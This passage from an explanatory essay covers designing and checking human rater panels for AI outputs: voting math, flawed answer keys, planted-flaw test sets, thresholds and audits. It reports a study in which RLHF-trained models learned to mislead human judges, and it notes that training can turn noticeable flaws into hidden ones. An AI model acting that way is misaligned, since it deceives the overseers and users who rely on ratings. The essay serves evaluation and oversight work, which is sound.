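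Breaking a judgment into narrow questions makes it much more reliable and leaves few disagreements for a vote to settle. All three of MKA's raters gave the same verdict on 99.7% of the criteria. The hard part is then choosing the questions. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists for their freelance projects but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, so they went back to one overall judgment.

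When people disagree because they value different things, Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply. A vote can still be a fair way to choose, and a larger panel will represent the population better if its members are a representative sample. Its verdict is then more accurate only as a measure of what most people prefer.

### When the answer key is wrong and the model is right

Some questions have a definite answer that even experts get wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations from leading theoretical physicists, who also supplied the solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right.

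The model seemed at first to have done worse because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they looked again and consulted the physicists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. The model's answer matched the corrected solution in every one of these cases.

A larger audit found a similar pattern. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine 308 apparent errors by an earlier OpenAI model on six physics tests. In 194 cases, the question or the reference answer was flawed. In another 95, the grading was wrong, often because software didn't recognise a correct formula written in a different form. The model was wrong in the remaining 19.

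These were mostly cases that the graders had marked wrong, so they don't show that reference answers are usually bad. But they do show that when a very accurate model disagrees with an expert, the model is often right. Suppose a model is right on 98% of yes-or-no questions and an expert on 90%, with independent errors. Their odds of being right are 49 to 1 and 9 to 1, so when they disagree, the model is right about 84% of the time.

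A second expert would change that. If two such experts independently gave the same answer and the model gave the other, the experts' combined odds would be 81 to 1, compared with the model's 49 to 1, and they would be right about 62% of the time. This is the earlier rule for panels of three, with the model as the best member. The rule fails if both experts learned the same faulty method.

Rechecking only the answers marked wrong also misses some errors. If a model repeats a mistake in the reference solution, the grader marks the answer right and nobody has a reason to check it.

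### Whether raters are usually right

Voting helps only if most raters are right about the case they are judging. GDPval, MKA and the Remote Labor Index all report how often raters agree, but agreement doesn't show whether most of them are right.

For two equally accurate raters with independent errors, the agreement formula from earlier gives 71% at an accuracy of 82%, but it gives the same figure at an accuracy of 18%. In the first case a majority of three would be right 92% of the time, and in the second only 8%. An average as low as 18% is hard to believe for experts in their own field, but it could easily happen on a particular type of flaw. (GDPval also allowed ties, so the figures are only illustrative.)

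A high agreement rate can mean even less when nearly every output fails. Evaluators in the Remote Labor Index agreed on 94.4% of their verdicts, but the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of the projects at random would agree 94.2% of the time. If the 94.4% counts pairs of evaluators, they disagreed on 5.6% of verdicts, more than twice the best agent's completion rate. In that case, many of the passes must have been close votes, or many of the fails must have had one vote to pass.

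Mazeika and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by rechecking all the work that passed. This catches bad work that two evaluators had accepted, but any good work that both had rejected stays rejected.

The evaluators were probably right about most of the failures, because many were obvious, which makes them kind cases in the terms used earlier. More than a third of the agents' work was incomplete, and about 18% of it included corrupted files. One typical fault was a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

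AI agents have improved a great deal since that test in October 2025, and better work has fewer obvious flaws. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. Their evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes judging projects that had taken professionals an average of 29 hours. GDPval's experts spent over an hour judging work on tasks that take about seven hours. A rater with so little time has to rely partly on signs of quality, such as a tidy layout, that can mislead all raters in the same way.

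### What raters like in common

GDPval shows how much appearance can matter. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best results of the models tested and excelled at document formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 excelled at following instructions and calculating correctly, and its losses were mainly due to formatting errors. This doesn't prove that the experts were fooled, because Patwardhan and colleagues didn't measure how often attractive but incorrect work won, and a client may reasonably care about layout.

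It does show that the vote mixes appearance with accuracy, and a larger panel can't separate them. If most raters miss a wrong total in the better-looking of two reports and so prefer it, a panel of nine is more likely to choose that report than a panel of three.

Raters may also share opinions about the companies behind the models. The experts in GDPval weren't told which model had produced each output, but the style sometimes revealed it. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. An expert who recognised a model could have favoured it or marked it down, and others with the same opinion of it could have done the same.

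None of these studies measured how correlated raters' errors are, which would require outputs with known flaws and many raters for each.

### Training on what raters approve

Unlike tumours, AI outputs can change in response to what reviewers miss, because developers train models to produce answers that raters approve of. Approval can rise because a model is right more often or because its mistakes are harder to notice.

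Jiaxin Wen and colleagues demonstrated the second effect in 2024, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way of training models on people's preferences. Human judges had three to ten minutes to assess answers to reading questions and programming problems. After the training, the models were better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks, and the judges accepted wrong answers more often. The models are now old and the judges had little time, so the size of the effect may be different today.

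Arithmetic shows why a panel wouldn't solve this. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right, 20 have a flaw that 80% of raters notice, and 10 have a flaw that only 20% notice. Raters never reject a right answer, and the developer keeps each answer that at least two of three raters approve.

| | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right answers | 70 | 70 |
| Flaws that 80% of raters notice | 20 | 2 |
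| Flaws that 20% of raters notice | 10 | 9 |
| Average chance that a rater notices a flaw | 60% | 31% |

The panel has reduced the share of flawed answers from 30% to about 14%. But a rater now notices the average remaining flaw less than half the time, so the same panel voting on similar answers would catch fewer flaws than a single rater. Training is more complicated than discarding bad answers, and its results may be worse if it also teaches the model to turn noticeable flaws into hidden ones.

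Whether a confident explanation raises the rating of a wrong answer depends on what the raters can check. If they run the program or recalculate the total, the explanation won't help, and training rewards correct answers.

Wrong answer keys cause a different problem. Ansari and colleagues warn that optimising a model for higher scores on flawed tests may reinforce bad answers and penalise correct reasoning. Where the key is wrong, a model would score higher by reproducing its mistakes than by getting the physics right.

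### How many ratings are worth paying for

In *Forest vs Tree* (2025), Pandita, Korn and colleagues at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more ratings per item. They simulated two models, one that gave the same mix of answers as human raters and one that did so with some noise added. They then asked how many ratings it took to tell reliably which model was closer to the humans.

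For every data set, a total of about 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough on at least one measure, nearly always with more than ten ratings per item. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues), found that as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than spreading the same total number of ratings over more items.

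The best split between more items and more ratings per item depends on the purpose. In *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), Korn and Welty explain that more ratings per item help capture the full range of opinion. If the aim is only to measure how often a model matches the majority, adding items generally helps more than adding raters.

Pandita and colleagues (2026) consider the fact that the same people usually rate many items. A strict rater is strict on all of them, so their ratings aren't independent evidence. In one collection of social media comments, the same raters judged batches of 20, and allowing for this raised the number of ratings needed for a reliable comparison on accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

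Even then, collecting one rating per comment required the fewest ratings in total for that measure. But for the chatbot safety conversations, the smallest total was 5,000 ratings, with 40 per conversation.

Another approach starts from how closely two raters' scores agree. If the correlation between single raters is r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

reliability = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

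*PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings made by language models, uses this formula to choose the number of raters. In an earlier collection of drawings, two people's creativity ratings correlated at 0.39. The formula then gives a reliability of 0.66 for the average of three raters, 0.84 for eight and 0.88 for 12. The researchers chose 12, partly in case the true correlation was lower.

The formula predicts how well a panel's scores would match those of another panel from the same pool. A taste that all the raters share raises the correlation between them, so it counts as reliability even when it has nothing to do with quality. The Google studies have a similar limit, because their simulations define the better model as the one that answers more like the raters.

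None of this work therefore shows how many raters are needed to catch a real mistake. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes that no method is widely adopted even for deciding how many items people need to review, and that treating human ratings as the gold standard is a practical choice. Under the majority rule, extra votes on a definite flaw are worth collecting only if most raters would notice it.

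## Setting up and checking a rater panel for AI outputs

To find out whether raters would notice a flaw, the people running a panel have to test the raters on flaws they already know about. The procedure has eight steps, and the table shows the source of the evidence for using each one with human raters. Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence on AI outputs.

| Step | Source of the evidence |
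|---|---|
| Ask a yes-or-no question and state the costs of errors | Narrow questions: AI outputs. Stated costs: theory and medicine |
| Build a test set whose answers don't come from the raters | AI outputs |
| Collect votes blind | Medicine, plus a related experiment on AI grading |
| Measure both error rates | AI outputs |
| Set the threshold on one half and test it on the other | Medicine |
| Add raters until the gain flattens | Medicine |
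| Keep the vote counts | Medicine, plus simulations with ratings of AI conversations |
| Audit some unanimous passes | Inference from medicine |

The example throughout is a batch of 1,000 answers from an AI system, 50 of them flawed. Each rater flags 70% of the flawed answers and 20% of the sound ones. A single rater catches 35 flawed answers and wrongly flags 190 sound ones.

### Ask a narrow question and state the costs

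Raters need a narrow question, like the one a radiologist answers when deciding whether to recall a patient for more tests. An example is "Does this answer contain a factual error that could change what the user does?" Asking "Is this a good answer?" leaves each rater to decide what "good" means.

Extra votes help little when raters understand the task differently. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated AI answers about mental health. Even the average of three experts' scores had a reliability of only 0.22 to 0.56, depending on what they rated. Reliability was lowest for professional boundaries and ethical disclaimers, because the experts disagreed about how far an AI system should go in its answers.

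A small pilot can show whether raters disagree because the question is unclear. When two raters disagree, each can look at the other's reason. If most disputes persist after they do, the question needs a clearer definition. In the chest X-ray study by Duggan and colleagues, disputes about where to set the cutoff tended to last longer than those about something a reader had overlooked.

The team also has to decide how bad a missed flaw is compared with a false alarm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human oversight as a signal detection task and lists the perceived downsides of errors and of stepping in among the influences on people's judgements. Raters who aren't told how bad each error is will make their own assumptions. In the example, a missed flaw is as bad as ten false alarms. Raters should get the same instructions during the test and afterwards, because new wording could shift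 their thresholds and change both error rates.

### Build a test set with known answers

For AI outputs, the nearest equivalent of a tissue diagnosis is a flaw planted in a sound answer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) points out that American regulators already use similar tests elsewhere. Airport screeners see fictitious weapons on their live X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories have to process samples with known results that are hidden from the staff.

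The researchers work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that has planted failures in records of AI agents' work to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. They found no published test of the people who review what such monitors flag. They propose measuring the share of planted failures that gets past both the monitors and the reviewers.

Flaws of the right difficulty are hard to plant. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems reviewed psychology papers with 100 errors planted in them. The first set of errors was so easy to find that the systems' scores left no room for improvement. Making good errors meant deleting text from the papers as well as adding mistakes.

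Planted flaws can also stand out because they don't fit the surrounding text. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters examined 50 contradictions that a language model had inserted into papers and judged that 34% of them didn't follow coherently from the neighbouring sentences. If raters catch nearly every planted flaw, or can guess which flaws are planted, the test will overstate how well they do in ordinary work.

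The answers in the test set need checking too. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) replaced some of an AI judge's scores for teaching videos with wrong ones to see whether 12 experts would object. *EduPanel* discarded 8 of the 34 planted errors because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. This made the remaining answers more trustworthy but also removed errors that only a specialist would notice.

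Real flaws that users or specialists found later are a useful addition, like cancers that appear after a clear mammogram. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues) provides ready-made data sets with annotated errors.

Companies that buy ratings often use "golden questions", which have known answers and are mixed in with the ordinary work. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) recommend using between a few tens and a hundred of them, with clear answers and the same format as the other questions. In an experiment with 90 people, golden questions separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones better than obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option".

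But the researchers chose the questions that a model of human preferences could answer with the most certainty. Most people probably get such questions right, so the questions can expose careless raters but can't show whether a careful rater would spot a subtle flaw. A test set for a panel also needs to include flaws that many raters miss.

Checking raters also requires enough planted flaws. With 50 flaws, a rater's measured sensitivity of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and with 100 flaws it is still 9. Raters may also behave differently if they suspect a test or see too many flaws. If 5% of 10,000 ordinary answers are already flawed, scattering 100 planted flaws among them would raise the share only to about 6%.

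### Collect the votes blind

Raters should vote without seeing other raters' votes or an AI checker's verdict, because second readers in English breast screening seemed to be swayed by seeing a colleague's decision to recall a patient. This advice comes mainly from medicine, but one experiment suggests that believing a judgement came from an AI can also affect how people respond to it. Monash University's *AI blind spot* reports that more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they thought an AI system, rather than a person, had given it.

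If raters need an AI checker's help, they can vote first and see its opinion afterwards. Dong and colleagues' experts did this, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.38 to 0.50 after they saw the AI judge's scores and reasons. Their scores also became somewhat more accurate, but people who see the same advice tend to agree more even when it is wrong. If agreement rises and raters don't catch more planted flaws, they are probably copying the AI or each other.

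### Measure both error rates

The test set needs sound answers as well as flawed ones, or a rater who flags everything would look perfect. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people rating AI-made images passed the attention checks by answering "Not at all harmful". Someone who gave that answer every time would have passed, so the researchers also looked for raters who chose "Not harmful" unusually often.

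A team can measure misses and false alarms on different material. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a test of an AI system that looks for mistakes in research papers. The researchers measured misses with 90 mistakes planted in 15 papers, and had people check what the system flagged in 60 published papers. That check shows what share of the flags are right, but a team also needs a count of sound items to work out the false-positive rate.

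Dong and colleagues found that their 12 experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the AI judge's correct scores. The experts caught 29% of the errors that were two points off on a five-point scale and 55% of those that were four points off.

These overall rates are almost the same as those of the nine cautious dermatologists in the earlier example, so majority rule would hurt here too. If the experts' errors were independent, a majority of five would catch 39% of the planted errors, fewer than one expert would. With a quorum of two, the five would catch 73% and raise false alarms on 8% of the correct scores, both better than a single expert.

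### Set the threshold on one half and test it on the other

The raters in the 1,000-answer example are less cautious. Their sensitivity of 0.70 is above one half and their false-positive rate of 0.20 is below it, so a majority vote is a reasonable starting point. The table shows how five of them would perform if their errors were independent.

| Votes needed to flag an answer | Flaws caught, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 |
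|---|---:|---:|
| One rater alone | 35 | 190 |
| 2 of 5 | 48 | 250 |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 42 | 55 |
| 4 of 5 | 26 | 6 |

Lowering the threshold from four votes to three adds about 3 false alarms for each extra flaw caught, and lowering it from three to two adds about 30. Since a missed flaw is as bad as ten false alarms in this example, three votes is the right threshold.

A real panel should use measured results instead of this calculation, and split its test set in half as Wolf and colleagues did with their mammograms. Different versions of the same answer should go in the same half, because otherwise the second half isn't really new.

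With 50 flaws in each half, a difference of up to about 14 percentage points in the panel's sensitivity could easily be due to chance. A much larger drop suggests that the threshold suited only the first half.

### Ten flaws that most raters miss

So far, every flaw in the example has been equally easy to notice. Suppose instead that only 15% of raters notice each of ten flaws, while about 84% notice each of the other 40. A single rater still catches 35 flaws on average and raises 190 false alarms.

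A majority of five now catches about 39 flaws instead of 42. Nearly 10 of the 11 it misses are among the ten hard ones, because pooling corrects scattered mistakes but not the ones raters share.

Agreement figures would not reveal the problem. Two raters give the same verdict on 67.5% of the 1,000 answers when all the flaws are equally hard, and on 68.3% when ten of them are hard to notice. Agreement rises slightly because most raters make the same mistake on the hard flaws.

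Lowering the threshold to two votes doesn't solve the problem either. The panel would catch only 2.6 more flaws and raise 195 more false alarms, or about 75 for each extra flaw.

Flaws in real AI outputs can differ at least as much in how easy they are to notice. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a planted defect that none of the visible checks caught. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts, with the share ranging from 8% to 75% by task.

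If those rates held for every rater and their errors were independent, a majority of five would catch the easiest defect 90% of the time and the hardest less than 1% of the time. Asking raters how sure they are wouldn't help much, because in 34 of the 43 failed attempts, participants rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

### Add raters until the gain flattens

The gains for radiologists levelled off at around nine readers. A team can find where its own gains level off by having, say, 15 raters judge the test set separately, then simulating panels of different sizes from their answers. The table shows the results this would give in the example under majority rule.

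| Raters per answer | Flaws caught, all equally hard | Flaws caught, ten hard to notice | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 35 | 35 | 190 |
| 3 | 39 | 38 | 99 |
| 5 | 42 | 39 | 55 |
| 9 | 45 | 40 | 19 |

If the measured gain is well below the gain predicted for independent raters, the panel's raters probably share many errors. Here, going from five raters to nine takes 4,000 more ratings. It avoids 36 false alarms but, if ten flaws are hard to notice, catches less than one more flaw.

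Having a specialist check each flagged answer may be a cheaper way to avoid those false alarms. A majority of five raters flags about 94 answers in all. If a specialist can check one answer for less than the cost of about 40 ordinary ratings, checking all 94 costs less than adding four raters to every answer.

Measuring agreement in a pilot, as *PainterBench* did with 30 drawings, can't replace this test, because in the example agreement barely changes when ten of the flaws become hard to notice.

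### Keep the vote counts

AI researchers who collect ratings commonly merge them into one label per item before releasing the data. Pandita and colleagues note that this erases disagreement, and that most data sets also lack the identifiers needed to follow a rater across items. A team that keeps the individual ratings and rater identifiers can try new thresholds later, see which decisions were close, and find raters whose standards have drifted.

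The table shows the expected vote counts for a panel of five when ten of the 50 flaws are hard to notice.

| Raters who flagged the answer | Answers | Flawed answers | Share flawed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 316 | 4.4 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 393 | 4.0 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 197 | 2.6 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 55 | 6.4 | 12% |
| 4 | 22 | 16.0 | 72% |
| 5 | 17 | 16.5 | 98% |

The panel is nearly always right when all five raters flag an answer but usually wrong when only three do, so flags with three votes are the first to check. However, an answer that all five passed is as likely to be flawed as one that passed by three votes to two, so a team that rechecked only the close votes would miss the flaws in unanimous passes.

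Duggan and colleagues suggest that another kind of scan may be necessary when radiologists can see something on an X-ray but can't agree what it is. For a disputed AI answer, the equivalent might be checking the original source or running a program.

### Audit some of the unanimous passes

An AI answer may never get the follow-up that reveals missed cancers, so someone has to recheck the answers that the raters passed. If all the flaws in the example were equally hard to notice, the answers that all five raters passed would almost certainly contain no flaws. With ten hard-to-notice flaws, those answers contain between four and five flaws on average.

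In a study by Dong and colleagues, a video about cell division placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage. All 12 experts, working without the AI judge, accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI judge flagged the error. Twelve more raters with the same background would probably have accepted the explanation too.

The audit should therefore use a more thorough method than another vote, such as review by a specialist who has plenty of time and can consult sources. It should start with a random sample so the team can estimate how many flaws remain. In the example, auditing 100 of the 316 unanimous passes would find no flaws about 22% of the time, and auditing 200 would find none about 4% of the time.

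A targeted audit can then find more flaws for the same money. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a way to find faulty questions in tests of AI models. Researchers looked for questions that unusually many models got wrong, then had a language model screen them for human review. They found flaws in 84% of the flagged questions.

If an audit finds a flaw that every rater passed, the team should add similar flaws to the test set. It should also repeat the audit when the AI system changes. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, estimated that ratings of one deployed agent stopped being informative after about five weeks, though they call the estimate imprecise.

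### What to buy instead of more votes

A rating budget is better spent on more items than on more ratings per item when the purpose is to compare systems or to find flaws in a large collection. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that system rankings were more stable when each document was rated once than when half as many documents were each rated twice.

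In the example, 5,000 ratings could cover 5,000 answers once instead of 1,000 answers five times. If flaws were equally common in the larger collection, single raters would catch about 175 of its 250 flaws, including seven or eight of the hard ones. The panel would catch 39 flaws in its 1,000 answers, including fewer than one hard flaw on average. But single ratings would also raise 950 false alarms, so rating each answer once makes sense only if false alarms take little effort to check.

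Better raters are worth paying for when a flaw takes skill to notice. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain.

More time per item may also help. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect, so the comparison doesn't prove that a longer time limit would help. An unusually fast finish is still a reason to check a rater's work.

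Alertness may matter as well as time. Participants caught half of the hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. With so few cases, the difference could partly be chance. It suggests that telling raters soon after they miss a planted flaw might keep them alert, though nobody seems to have tested this on rater panels.

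Checking tools are the best addition to a panel when people can't easily see a flaw but software can test for it. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest AI systems found 57–73% of the subtlest errors planted in research papers, while the weakest found fewer than 5% of the most blatant ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* found that different models tend to catch different errors, so using two different tools may be more useful than running one tool twice.

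If a tool finds 60% of the flaws that the panel of five missed and wrongly flags 5% of the sound answers the panel passed, it would catch six or seven more flaws and raise about 45 more false alarms. Four more raters would catch less than one additional flaw.
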